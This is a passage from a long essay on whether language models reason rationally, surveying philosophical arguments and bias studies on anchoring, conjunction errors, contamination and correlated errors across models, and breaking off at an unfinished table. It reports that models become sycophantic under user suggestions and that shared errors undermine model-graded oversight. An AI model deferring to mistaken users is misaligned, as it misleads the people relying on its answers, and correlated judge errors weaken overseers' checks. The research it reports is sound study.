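Hofweber and colleagues use an argument from the philosopher James Joyce to explain why this matters to anything that aims at the truth. Give each true claim the value 1 and each false claim the value 0, and measure inaccuracy by the squared distance between credence and truth. Exactly one of the two opposite claims is true, so the model's inaccuracy is

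(1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.6)² = 0.52

With a credence of 0.5 in each claim, the inaccuracy would be 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50, so the coherent pair is more accurate whichever claim is true. This is no reason for a model built only to predict text to have coherent credences, because the text it predicts contradicts itself.

Hofweber and colleagues suggest that in practice it may be enough to count only "yes" and "no". That shortcut is risky given Huang's results. A model that leans towards the word "no" would get low credences for both a claim and its opposite, even if it gave a clear and stable judgement in its own words.

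Incoherence in a chatbot's output is also hard to interpret. A chatbot that contradicts itself might be failing to be coherent, or it might be accurately reproducing contradictions in the text it learned from. According to Hofweber and colleagues, the second explanation doesn't apply to people, because the world they learn from contains no contradictions. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to train a model from scratch on text with a known amount of contradiction.

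Hofweber and colleagues tested whether rational norms have some effect on language models. The model's probabilities tracked the amount of incoherence in its training text, which they take as largely favourable to the idea. But a program that only copied the statistics of that text would do the same. When the researchers changed one of the model's beliefs, the results fell far short of those of an ideal Bayesian reasoner.

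Hofweber and colleagues think that norms for revising beliefs over time don't yet apply to models, because it is unclear what would count as a model's evidence. Their argument does not cover the disease problem, because a model that accepts the figures in the question and answers 95% holds incoherent probabilities at a single moment.

### Whether anything that thinks must be rational

Stoljar and Zhang (2024), in *Why ChatGPT doesn’t think*, go further and argue that ChatGPT is not a thinker:

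1. If ChatGPT thinks, it is rational.
2. If ChatGPT thinks, it is not rational.
3. So ChatGPT does not think.

They call a thinker rational if most of its inferences are correct, and an inference correct if its premises entail or support its conclusion. They defend the second premise by arguing that any premises ChatGPT had would be about words. For example, "Paris" usually follows "the capital of France is" in English sentences, but they think that concluding from this that Paris *is* the capital would confuse words with things. They overlook that facts about what people write can be good evidence about the world. Someone who had never been to France could learn its capital from the same sentences.

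The first premise resembles Dennett's claim that only a rational system can have beliefs. Stoljar and Zhang support it with the case of a supposed thinker who never responds correctly to evidence, and say it would be better to conclude that this is not a thinker at all. Even if they are right about that case, it follows only that a thinker must get *some* inferences right, whereas their premise is that a thinker must get most of them right.

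Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, reject the first premise. They argue that if a model is irrational, it thinks, because being irrational means making incorrect inferences, and even an incorrect inference is a kind of thinking. For example, a maths teacher who finds a bad step in a pupil's work concludes that the pupil inferred badly, not that the pupil made no inference.

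Smithies, Lennon and Samuels take a similar view of belief in *Delusions and Madmen*. They hold that norms of rationality apply to anyone with beliefs, but that a believer can break those norms to any extent. We can imagine more and more extreme forms of ordinary human irrationality, and they see no point at which the beliefs would have to disappear. They don't think the psychology experiments alone establish this. All the leading theories allow that people often reason well, so the results rule out only the view that believers must be perfectly rational, which hardly anyone defends.

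The view of Smithies and colleagues removes one obstacle to saying that models have beliefs but introduces another. They think we understand belief partly from the inside, through feelings of conviction. If models have no feelings, it is unclear what their beliefs would consist of.

### Whether models only associate

Gottlieb and colleagues suspect that models, if they think at all, only associate one thing with another, as a person might think of lawyers on hearing the word "unscrupulous". Association is neither rational nor irrational, so a mind that did nothing else would be arational rather than irrational.

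They distinguish inferences from associations by what can change them. A person who vomits after eating lutefisk, a Nordic fish dish, may feel sick at the smell of it for years. Learning that someone had poisoned the fish won't help, because the link is an association and doesn't respond to reasons. It weakens only if the person is repeatedly exposed to the fish without getting sick, or if the fish is paired with something pleasant. An inference can change when someone offers a reason against it.

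Gottlieb and colleagues then go through the ways of changing a model. Further training on text works like repeated exposure. A model that has learned to follow "sleep" with "furiously" will stop doing so after training on all of Wikipedia, where the words rarely occur together. Training on ratings works like reward and punishment. Changing the temperature alters the output without acting on any particular train of thought, rather like putting an electrode in someone's brain.

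That leaves conversation, where a user can offer reasons. But a model's parameters don't change during a conversation, and Gottlieb and colleagues think a model's beliefs would have to be stored in its parameters. If so, a model can't come to believe what a user tells it, and it can't change an answer for a reason it doesn't believe.

Most of the argument depends on this step, which is doubtful. Gottlieb and colleagues count both lasting beliefs and passing judgements as thoughts. A passing judgement might exist only in the temporary activity that a prompt triggers, just as a person can use a phone number without memorising it.

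They also concede that learning from examples in a prompt doesn't look much like association. Given that 1 goes with 3, 2 with 5 and 3 with 7, a model can work out that 4 goes with 9. The chatbot that seems to answer the disease problem by subtracting the false positive rate from 100% is a similar case. That rule is bad for this problem, but applying a bad rule still counts as inference under one of the theories Gottlieb and colleagues discuss.

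### Strange errors and the case for belief

On Stich's account, we ascribe beliefs to others by assuming that they are like us. He was writing about people, so applying his account to language models is an inference. If the account is right, we have less reason to say that a model believes anything the stranger its errors are.

In *Do Animals Have Beliefs?*, Stich (1979) sets out a similar puzzle about a dog, Fido, who sees his master bury a bone and digs in that spot. We would naturally say that Fido believes there is a bone there. But Fido has no idea what bones do in a body, and he couldn't be taught the difference between a real bone and a well-flavoured plastic one. We would not credit a person that ignorant with beliefs about bones, so although Fido seems to believe something, we can't say what it is.

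The small Llama 2 model contradicted itself on the Monty Hall problem, so it is even less clear what belief about the doors one could ascribe to it. The 95% answer to the disease problem is easy to describe as a belief, since many people give it too. On Stich's account, then, "irrational" best suits a model's human-like errors, and evidence that its other errors are alien is also evidence against calling them irrational. Smithies and colleagues would disagree, since they allow that a believer can be arbitrarily bizarre.

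Researchers can study a model's choices without settling any of this. Jessica Hullman's *A decision theorist walks into a seminar* (2026) uses an invented dialogue to make fun of the difficulty. A speaker wants to explain how models' reported beliefs and medical decisions reveal how much they value different outcomes. The audience objects to "beliefs", then to "risk", "representation" and even "states", until time runs out. The speaker points out that people's reported beliefs also vary with how the question is asked and often break the rules of probability.

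For example, a model might estimate a 30% chance that a patient has an infection and recommend antibiotics. If it is minimising expected harm, this implies that a missed infection is at least 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, times as bad as an unnecessary prescription. For a second patient with the same stakes, it estimates a 40% chance but advises against antibiotics, which implies a ratio of at most 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. No single set of values fits both decisions, whether or not the 30% and 40% are beliefs.

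However, the percentages may not have affected the advice. The fault could then lie in what the model reports rather than in how it decides. In a reply to readers, Hullman wrote that she was not recommending casual talk of models' beliefs, and that the choice of words was "messy either way".

If models turn out to have no beliefs, their errors will be just as patterned. They will be defects, like those of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, and users will still be able to predict and allow for them. But developers could not expect correcting one error to correct related ones. A person who comes to understand why the prevalence of a disease matters should also do better on a question about smoke alarms, whereas a developer who fixed a model's answer to the medical question would have to test the smoke alarm question separately.

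### Judging a rule by where it works

The objection to the standard itself applies whether or not models have beliefs. Gigerenzer argues that reasoning is rational if it achieves the reasoner's goals in the environment where it is used, even if it breaks the rules of logic or probability. He calls this *ecological rationality*.

Suppose 10% of the sick children in a village have a certain infection. A rash appears in 80% of the children who have it and 20% of those who don't. If a child has the rash, the chance of infection is

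(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.20) = 0.08/0.26 ≈ 31%

Now suppose a healer has seen 100 sick children, of whom 26 had the rash, and 8 of those 26 had the infection. She gets the same answer, 8/26, without considering how common the infection is, because the counts already reflect it. People do better on problems like this when the question gives frequencies, as Smithies and colleagues note, and some evolutionary psychologists conclude that human minds are adapted to counts. On this view, someone who neglects the base rate in a question stated in percentages is using a method that works well for cases met one at a time.

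Gigerenzer also defends simple rules that deliberately ignore information. A baker could forecast demand with a formula that uses the weather, the holidays and the day of the week. With only a few weeks of records, the formula might be right on average but vary by about 30 loaves depending on which weeks the records cover. A simple rule might come out 10 loaves too low on average but vary by only 20. Error is the squared statistical bias plus the variance, so the formula's error is 0 + 900 = 900 and the simple rule's is 100 + 400 = 500. The baker should therefore keep the simple rule despite its systematic error.

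A model's systematic errors might likewise be a side effect of a rule that usually works well. Whether that is so depends on what counts as the model's environment.

### Training text, requests and tests

A model's habit of choosing C when it has no idea of the answer could be judged against its training text, the test it is taking, or what users ask for. If C was the correct option in 28% of the multiple-choice questions in the training text, the habit will be right 28% of the time on questions like those, which is better than guessing among four options. On a test with the correct answers spread evenly over four options, it scores 25%, the same as guessing, and on a test where every correct answer is A, it scores 0%. Most user requests have no lettered options.

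Users' requests are the best test of a model's rules. Success on the training text can explain how a model acquired a rule, but Gigerenzer's standard is whether the rule succeeds where the reasoner uses it. By that standard, decoding a user's "dbv" as "cat" is a mistake, even if the habit behind it suits the training text.

This choice also limits what a test can prove. A rule might fail only on questions containing a certain kind of lure, which occurs in 1 of every 200 user requests. The rule would lower accuracy for those users by half a percentage point, but a test in which half the questions contain the lure would show a failure rate of 50%. Only the first figure measures how well the rule suits its environment. An evaluator who wants to answer Gigerenzer's objection therefore needs to know how often the lure occurs in real use and how much harm each error does.

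### Making the best of limited computation

According to *Resource-rational analysis*, a reasoner is rational if it makes the best possible use of limited time, memory and computation, and even the best use may leave some predictable error.

Anchoring can arise in this way. A builder estimates the price of a job by starting from her last quote, which happens to be £40 away from the right figure. Each minute of thought halves the remaining error, and each minute costs her £3 of working time. If every pound of error costs her a pound, her total cost is:

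| Minutes of thought | Remaining error | Cost of time | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | £40 | £0 | £40 |
| 1 | £20 | £3 | £23 |
| 2 | £10 | £6 | £16 |
| 3 | £5 | £9 | £14 |
| 4 | £2.50 | £12 | £14.50 |

She should stop after three minutes, which leaves her estimate £5 too close to the previous quote. All her estimates will lean towards their starting points, and an experimenter would find a clear anchoring effect. But thinking for longer would cost her more than it saved.

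A language model that has to answer at once can do only a fixed amount of computation before its first word, so some of its errors may be excusable for a similar reason. If an error disappears when an evaluator lets the model reason for longer, the limit probably caused it, but an error that remains needs another explanation. In earlier results, reasoning at length removed most of Claude Sonnet 4.5's yes–no effect but did little to reduce anchoring in GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

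Limited resources excuse an error only if the error saves some of them. Answering "no" takes as much computation as answering "yes", so it is hard to see what a model would save by leaning towards "no". It also matters whose resources are saved. The builder saves her own time, whereas the developer or user decides how much computation to buy for a model. The trade-off may be sensible for them, but that is a fact about the whole system, not about how the model reasons.

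### Why natural language resists the standard

Recht (2026), in *The Rationality of the Language Machines*, objects to applying mathematical standards to chatbots for a different reason. Ordinary language is always ambiguous and changing, but decision theory needs unambiguous problems with every option, probability and value specified. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave a job has specified none of these. Recht compares relying on such advice to consulting a magic eight ball, a toy that gives stock answers at random.

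Recht doesn't mean this as a defence of chatbots. Models can recite the principles of mathematical rationality, he writes, and can easily write a program that applies them, but most people just ask them for advice in words. Even when users press chatbots for rational answers, he finds mistakes that "aren't even logical, let alone rational".

His point about ambiguity is strongest where the question leaves room for interpretation. No agreed calculation shows whether someone should leave a job, and even in the Linda problem a reader might take "probable" to mean "plausible". The point is weak for the disease problem, where the question gives every figure, and for a model that gives opposite answers to two questions with the same meaning. When he complains about illogical mistakes, Recht himself assumes that some standards still apply.

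### Holding a model to its own norms

A critic can avoid the dispute over standards by judging a model by a standard it has endorsed. Suppose a chatbot states that two things together can never be more probable than one of them alone, then ranks "feminist bank teller" as more probable than "bank teller". The ranking contradicts the chatbot's own statement, so the critic does not need to show that probability theory is the right standard for everyone. The double standard that Vitali and Banaji found in GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet is open to the same criticism.

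This objection works better against the appeal to Gigerenzer than against the argument from belief. A defender of simple rules could still say that the chatbot endorsed the wrong principle, but would have to explain why it should keep stating a principle that it does well to ignore. Someone who denies that models have beliefs will say that the chatbot never endorsed anything and only produced two sentences, one common in statistics textbooks and the other common in people's answers to the Linda problem.

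An experiment could test whether the rule a model states guides its answers. The evaluator would ask the model for the rule, point out that its ranking breaks it, and then, in the same conversation, give it new problems of the same form and control problems where the rule makes no difference. A model that only repeats textbook sentences might apologise and keep making the mistake. If the model instead corrected its answers on the new problems and left the controls unchanged, the rule would be guiding its answers. That result would also challenge Gottlieb and colleagues' position, because the model would have changed its answers in response to a reason, with no change to its parameters.

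## Whether the patterns persist in newer models

Developers replace their models every few months. An error that disappears in a better model was probably a limitation of an early system. If the error persists, or an equally predictable one replaces it, the claim that AI systems are systematically irrational still holds.

### The rise and fall of the intuitive answer

*Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models* (Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, 2023) provides the best-known evidence that the errors disappear. The study tested ten OpenAI models, from GPT-1 to the GPT-4 version of ChatGPT, on 150 puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem. In one, a potato and a camera cost $1.40 together, and the potato costs $1 more than the camera. The tempting answer for the price of the camera is $0.40, but the right answer is $0.20. In another, a colony of bats doubles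 every day and fills a cave in 60 days. The tempting answer for when the cave was half full is 30 days, but the right answer is 59.

| | Right | Intuitive but wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (davinci-003) | 5% | 80% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96% | 0% |
| 455 people | 38% | 55% |

The weakest models rarely gave the intuitive answer, because they could hardly parse the question. GPT-1 answered the bat puzzle with "a lot". Intuitive answers made up less than 5% of responses in the early models, 21% in a mid-sized version of GPT-3 and 70% to 90% in the largest versions. The error appeared as models improved, then disappeared with further improvement. Someone who saw only the first half of this trend would have predicted that better models would be more biased.

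The same thing happened with 50 questions that contained a false assumption, such as which artist designed the Sagrada Família in Madrid. The church is in Barcelona, but GPT-3 overlooked errors like this in 72% of the questions. Hagendorff and colleagues also asked the model separately where the church was, and counted the mistake as intuitive, rather than a gap in knowledge, only if it answered correctly. ChatGPT-4 pointed out the false assumption in 88% of the questions, compared with 18% for GPT-3.

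Later tests of famous puzzles have mostly had similar results. *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models* reports that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did significantly better than people on Wason's selection task in English, Hebrew and Russian, except for ChatGPT in Russian. But the models still showed signs of the availability heuristic when they judged how common words were, and the effect varied by language.

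### Twenty problems that newer models find hard

*How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, 2026) reports that the latest commercial models no longer make the errors that earlier studies found on classic cognitive tests, but it gives no figures for this. The models did much worse in the paper's main experiment, which used less familiar problems.

Models from eight companies, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1, Grok 4 and DeepSeek V3.2, answered 50 ordinary exercises from an Italian university textbook on probability and 20 problems with counterintuitive answers, four times each. Each model was tested with and without extended reasoning. Average accuracy was 0.96 on the ordinary exercises and 0.59 on the counterintuitive problems. GPT-5.4 with reasoning scored highest on the counterintuitive problems, at 0.84.

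The 37-point gap is too large to be due to chance, even with only 20 problems, but it could have causes other than bias. According to Avena and colleagues, the counterintuitive problems need only elementary probability, but they may still be harder than the textbook exercises for reasons unrelated to intuition. Accuracy scores also don't show how many of the wrong answers were the tempting one. A comparison with equally long problems that lack the trap would help show whether bias explains the gap.

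In another experiment, the researchers added a wrong suggestion from the user to each problem. Models tend to agree with users even when the users are mistaken, a tendency known as sycophancy. The suggestion was usually the answer a human bias would produce, so agreeing with the user and following intuition usually led to the same error.

| What the user added | Average relative fall in accuracy |
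|---|---|
| A wrong answer that fits a human bias | 11% |
| The same answer with a flawed argument written by the researchers | 7% |
| A wrong answer and argument that a model had produced earlier | 34% |

A model that scored 0.60 without suggestions would therefore score about 0.40 with the model-written arguments. Every configuration lost accuracy, and extended reasoning did not clearly protect against the loss. DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 Plus were among the best performers without suggestions but were highly vulnerable to the model-written arguments.

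The model may be persuaded by the argument itself rather than deferring to the user, since model-written arguments made much more difference than bare suggestions. An evaluator could test for deference by presenting the same argument as a stranger's homework. Either way, anyone who knows what the user has suggested can partly predict the model's mistake, so the error is systematic even if it isn't a classic bias.

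### Whether models have met the questions before

Models may do well on classic tests because the questions and solutions were in their training data, a problem researchers call test contamination. A high score may then reflect memorization more than skill.

Avena and colleagues tested models on famous paradoxes and on disguised versions that told a different story but kept the same mathematical structure. The models got nearly all the famous versions right, apart from Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within every group reverses in the combined figures. Performance fell by more than 20% on average when the paradoxes were disguised.

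That figure is only a rough measure of contamination. Some of the stronger models identified the original puzzle despite the new story, which would make the drop understate contamination. The new story may also be harder to follow than the old one, which would make the drop overstate it.

A disguised version of the Monty Hall problem gives better evidence because its right answer is the opposite of the original's. Three doors hide a car, an ordinary sheep and a "golden" sheep. The contestant wants the golden sheep because its owner will pay well for its return. She picks a door. The host, who can't tell the sheep apart, opens another door that hides a sheep, and it turns out to be the ordinary one. Should she switch?

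Suppose she plays 600 times. In about 200 games she picks the golden sheep, and the host always reveals the ordinary one. In another 200 she picks the ordinary sheep, so the host reveals the golden one, and these games don't match the puzzle. In the last 200 she picks the car, and the host reveals the ordinary sheep about half the time. That leaves about 300 games that match the puzzle, and she wins 200 of them by staying. Several models still told her to switch, which is the right answer to the original problem, and poor arithmetic alone would not explain why they chose that answer.

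Hagendorff and colleagues tried to avoid contamination by writing new puzzles. This rules out memorised answers, but a model could still have learned the method from other puzzles of the same form. To find the price of the camera, for example, it only has to subtract $1 from $1.40 and halve the result. When the researchers placed solved puzzles before the question, GPT-3's accuracy on one type rose from 2% to 92% after two examples. Its accuracy rose from 12% to 92% on the doubling puzzles after seven examples, and from 0% to 78% on puzzles like the camera one after thirty.

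*Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022), an earlier version of the study, says that ChatGPT had probably seen enough similar puzzles in training to answer them without working them out. It says this explanation is less likely for the questions with false assumptions, which have little in common with one another.

Learning a method from examples is legitimate, since students learn mathematics the same way. If a model applies the method to every problem that needs it, the old error is gone. But the model may also apply it to problems that only look similar, as the golden sheep example shows.

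### Changing the words and keeping the logic

*A Peek into Token Bias* (Jiang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) presents a more precise test of whether models depend on familiar wording. It defines a model as token-biased if changing some of the words in a problem, but not its logic, shifts the model's answers in a predictable direction.

One of their problems is about a Taylor Swift tour in 2027. The model has to decide whether it is more likely that her first show flops, or that it flops but she goes on to sell more than a million tickets. A second version replaces her name with "Lauren". By the conjunction rule, the first option is right in both versions. But Swift's fame makes huge sales easy to believe, so her name might make a model more likely to choose the second option.

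If a model gets both versions right or both wrong, the pair reveals nothing about the effect of the name. The test therefore uses only the pairs in which the model got one version right. GPT-4o had 22 such pairs out of 100. It was right only without the celebrity's name in 19 of them, and right only with it in 3. If the name made no difference, these pairs should split like coin tosses, and a split of at least 19 to 3 in that direction would occur about once in 2,300 experiments. For larger numbers, statisticians use an approximation called McNemar's test:

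z = (19 − 3) / √(19 + 3) ≈ 3.4

A z-value above about 2 would be unusual if the name had no effect. Jiang and colleagues also adjusted their threshold for the number of tests they ran.

One study tested nine models with six styles of prompt. The celebrity's name had a significant effect in only 19 of the 54 combinations, although the paper reports a significant effect in all of them. When GPT-4o was first given three solved problems, its answers were equally correct with and without the famous name in every pair.

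A detail that suits the story had a much larger effect. In one example, Kai is a community leader who cares about his cultural heritage. The model compares "Kai is a law enforcement worker" with a longer option, which adds that he joins cultural preservation groups in one version and that he learns the ukulele in the other. The researchers made 400 such pairs of problems from everyday stories, news reports and medical cases. Given no examples or special instructions, GPT-4o got only the version with the irrelevant detail right in 360 pairs, and only the version with the fitting detail right in 5. It therefore committed the conjunction fallacy on at least 90% of the problems with a fitting detail, even though it could explain the Linda problem itself.

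This result resembles a human bias more than a quirk about words, since fitting details also mislead people. Some of the stories may also have been open to another reading. In one, the question is whether a hungry woman with an empty fridge is more likely to buy food, or to buy food *because* of some plausible reason. A reader could take this to mean "which is the better explanation?"

Jiang and colleagues' most famous example is less convincing. They showed models a solved version of the Linda problem before each question, then replaced it with one about a man called Bob. GPT-4 Turbo did worse with Bob, getting 110 questions right only after the Linda example and 13 right only after the Bob one. But Bob also has a different life story, and the right option comes second in his problem and first in Linda's. The right option also comes first in most of the test questions they print, so a model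 that copied the position of the example's answer would do better with Linda.

Other changes of wording affected models in opposite directions. Attributing the premises of faulty arguments to sources such as Bloomberg and MIT made GPT-4o much worse at spotting the fault, but made GPT-3.5 better. One such argument was "All roses are flowers. Some flowers fade quickly. Therefore some roses fade quickly."

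Jiang and colleagues show that surface wording sometimes affects language models' answers, which is also true of people. Their test can't establish their broader conclusion that the models are not yet genuine reasoners. In 78 of 100 pairs of celebrity problems, the name made no difference to whether GPT-4o was right.

Their models date from 2024 or earlier. The closest evidence about newer models is the drop that Avena and colleagues found on disguised paradoxes. Because the disguise changed the whole story, the drop doesn't show which words the models depended on. Some 2026 models are also sensitive to features that people would mostly ignore, such as the order of the options, which affected GPT-5.2 in Chinese.

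### Better beliefs and more human preferences

As models improve, some biases may disappear and others may grow stronger. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta 16 questions from the psychology of judgement, running each question 100 times. Ten questions were about beliefs, such as estimates of probability, and six were about preferences, such as attitudes to risk.

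One preference question has two parts. In the first, you receive $1,000 and then choose between another $500 for certain and an even chance of another $1,000 or nothing. In the second, you receive $2,000 and then choose between losing $500 for certain and an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing. In both parts, the choice is between ending up with $1,500 for certain and having an even chance of ending up with $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the certain option in the first part and gamble in the second. Someone who cared only about the final amount would choose the same way both times.

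The table shows how many questions each company's leading model answered mostly rationally and how many it answered mostly in a human-like way, meaning with the irrational answer that most people give.

| Model | Rational on beliefs (of 10) | Human-like on preferences (of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 10 | 5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 8 | 4 |
| GPT-4 | 8 | 3 |
| Llama 3 70B | 5 | 3 |

Model families differed, as did individual models. Across all three versions of each family, Gemini models were about 23 percentage points less likely than OpenAI's to answer the preference questions rationally, and Llama models were 25 points less likely to answer the belief questions rationally.

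Larger and newer models gave more rational answers to questions about beliefs but more human-like answers to questions about preferences. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro was mostly rational on all ten belief questions, compared with five for the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash and two for the older Gemini 1.0 Pro. On preferences, Claude 2 gave mostly human-like answers to one question, the small Claude 3 Haiku to three, and the larger Claude 3 Opus to four.

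More realistic tasks produced the same contrast. When models predicted the next values in a random series, the smaller ones expected past movements to persist for too long, as people do, while the larger ones were more accurate. But when models decided how much to invest in a share after seeing a chart of its price, the larger ones responded more like people to the chart's most eye-catching features.

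Bini and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more statistics from their training text, and that training on people's ratings teaches models people's preferences. They did not test either explanation. The questions come from published experiments, so contamination could explain the good answers on beliefs, but it doesn't easily explain the preferences. If a model's training text included the $1,000 question, it probably also included an explanation of why the usual pair of choices is inconsistent.

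The models saw both parts of such questions in a single prompt, with an instruction to treat them as separate, so their contradictory choices were not just random differences between conversations. Reusens and colleagues cite work by Cedro and colleagues in which larger and more recent models had sharper and more stable preferences. Greater stability would not necessarily make a model more rational, because it can be stable in a preference that decision theory counts as a mistake.

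These results count against the idea that all biases are limitations of early systems. But they come from only six preference questions, and developers have since replaced the models tested several times.

### What longer reasoning and warnings can fix

Reasoning models should be misled less often than ordinary ones. Avena and colleagues found that extended reasoning made a modest difference on the textbook exercises and a much larger one on the counterintuitive problems, with Mistral Large 3 the only exception. Some pairs may have differed in more than reasoning, since the results for Alibaba include both Qwen 3.5 Flash and Qwen 3.5 Plus.

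Older experiments changed only the instructions to a single model:

| Study | Model and change to the prompt | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hagendorff and colleagues | GPT-3, told to use algebra | Intuitive answers to puzzles | 80% | 29% |
| Hagendorff and colleagues | GPT-3, told to check for invalid assumptions | False assumptions missed | 72% | 28% |
| Sumita and colleagues | GPT-3.5, asked for its reasons | Following a stated majority | 52% | 37% |
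| Sumita and colleagues | GPT-3.5, asked for its reasons | Choosing whichever answer came first | 20% | 21% |
| Jiang and colleagues | GPT-4o, told to think step by step | Accuracy lost to a fitting detail | 89 points | 70 points |
| Jiang and colleagues | GPT-4o, shown three solved problems | Accuracy lost to a fitting detail | 89 points | 0 points |

In the first row, writing out the algebra raised GPT-3's share of right answers from 5% to 28%, but most of its answers were still wrong. Its share of unusual wrong answers rose from 15% to 43%. Less predictable errors replaced many of the predictable ones, so GPT-3 became less biased but was still unreliable.

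Written reasoning explains only part of the improvement in ChatGPT. When Hagendorff and colleagues told ChatGPT-4 to give the shortest possible answer, its accuracy fell only from 95% to 88%, and intuitive errors reappeared in 10% of its answers.

In GPT-4o, reasoning even made the best remedy less effective. Including three solved problems in the prompt removed the effect of a fitting detail when the model answered directly. When the prompt also included step-by-step reasoning, the detail still lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by about 17 points.

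Whether reasoning helps also depends on the bias, as the earlier results on yes–no answers and anchoring showed. This may be because a chain of thought helps most when it includes a calculation that exposes the mistake. Estimating next week's temperature or choosing between a gamble and a certain sum offers no such check.

Warnings like those Sumita and colleagues tested can help too. Jiang and colleagues improved models' results by telling them that a question was about the conjunction fallacy. But whoever writes such a warning has to know which bias to expect, and ordinary users seldom do. The longer of the two hints Jiang's group used also gave away the answer, because it told the model always to choose the option with a single event. An evaluator would need control questions where the longer option is right to find out whether a warning improves reasoning.

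Bini and colleagues gave models a more general instruction, to think of themselves as rational investors who follow decision theory. This had less effect, making the answers to both kinds of question only modestly more rational. Adding further useful information to the instruction did not reduce the biases.

### Models that nobody in these studies tested

Avena and colleagues tested no Claude model and nothing newer than GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1. Hagendorff and colleagues, Jiang and colleagues, and Bini and colleagues used much older models. None of these studies provides direct evidence about GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4 Argon. The reversal between GPT-3 and ChatGPT is a good reason not to guess whether the patterns persist in these newer models.

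The consistency test by Graham and colleagues provides some indirect evidence about Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. But a model would pass that test whether it no longer had the classic biases or gave the same biased answer every time.

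## Whether different errors share a common cause

A model might anchor on irrelevant numbers, ignore base rates and favour the first option in a list. These errors could have separate causes or a single one. A single cause would be strong evidence of systematic irrationality, because unrelated errors would occur together only by chance. A developer who removed that cause would fix all three errors, and a user who noticed one could expect the others.

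Stanovich and West looked for common causes of people's errors by correlating their scores on different tests. With language models, researchers can also compare the mistakes of hundreds of models, retrain a model on different data, and change the numbers inside it while it runs.

### Different models with the same wrong answers

If errors were random slips, two models that missed the same question would often choose different wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two such models choose the same wrong answer. On a four-option question, two models picking at random among the three wrong options would agree a third of the time.

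| Source of the answers | Models | Questions | Agreement expected by chance | Average agreement found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 33% | 60% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 13% | 42% |

Every pair of models on Hugging Face agreed more often than chance predicts, as did 97.5% of the pairs on Helm. The chance rate is lower for Hugging Face because most of its questions have ten options.

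When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more often if they came from the same company, were similar in size, or shared an architecture. More accurate models also agreed more often. On Helm, the figures imply that two models of average accuracy from different companies agree on about 60% of the questions they both miss, rising to about 74% if each is one standard deviation more accurate than average. One Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, agreed on 99.87%.

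Two models with otherwise unrelated errors can pick the same wrong answer more often than random choice predicts, because test writers try to make wrong options tempting and succeed more with some than with others. Suppose the three wrong options on a question attract 70%, 20% and 10% of the models that err. Two such models would then agree 54% of the time (0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.54), compared with 33% if they chose at random. A mistake in the answer key would also create agreement, because two models that both gave the right answer would seem to share an error. Giving the same questions to people would help show how much of the agreement comes from the questions themselves.

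Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure that adjusts for accuracy, since two good models will agree often just by being right:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 70% of four-option questions correctly. If their results were independent, they would both be right 49% of the time and make the same mistake 3% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 1/3), so they would agree on 52% of the questions. If they actually agree on 76%, CAPA is (0.76 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or 0.5. When the models' probabilities for each option are available, CAPA uses those instead of single answers.

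Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models in its group from other developers. CAPA rose with accuracy, which suggests that better models make more similar mistakes. But CAPA also rises when models find the same questions easy. If both models in the example got the same 70 questions right and picked wrong options at random on the other 30, CAPA would be 0.58, even though their wrong answers matched no more often than chance. Kim and colleagues' measure avoids this problem because it counts only the questions that both models get wrong, and it also rises with accuracy.

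Shared errors weaken the common safeguard of asking several models and taking the majority answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4%. Some of these mistakes may come from missing knowledge, since models that had never learned a Colombian rule might sensibly guess that the same, more common foreign rule applied.

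*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions that all 37 of its models missed. If the models picked wrong answers at random, the most popular wrong answer to such a question should attract about 23% of them. On seven of the questions, at least 36 of the 37 models chose the same wrong answer. Agreement this close could come from mistakes in the answer key, which researchers should rule out before blaming the models.

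Shared errors also make it harder to use one model to grade another, because a judge that makes the same mistake will mark it as correct. Goel and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B grade written answers without an answer key. It marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. On multiple-choice versions of the same questions, graded with a key, Llama scored higher, 51% to 41%.

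### What training contributes

Agreement between models shows that they have something in common, but not that different kinds of error are connected. If most of a model's cognitive biases came from *pretraining* (the first stage of training, on a huge amount of text) or from *finetuning* (the later stage, on instructions and good answers), those biases would at least share an origin.

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested this by swapping the finetuning data of two models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, which originally differed in both pretraining and finetuning. They finetuned each model on each set of instructions, which gave four combinations, and repeated each combination three times with different random seeds, which change details such as the order of the training examples.

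The researchers then scored every model on 32 biases, 30 of them from Malberg and colleagues' tests. This gave each model a profile of 32 numbers, so they could measure how far apart any two profiles were. Models finetuned on the same instructions should have similar profiles if finetuning produced the biases, and models with the same base should if pretraining did.

| How the models were grouped | Average distance within a group | Average distance between groups | Silhouette score |
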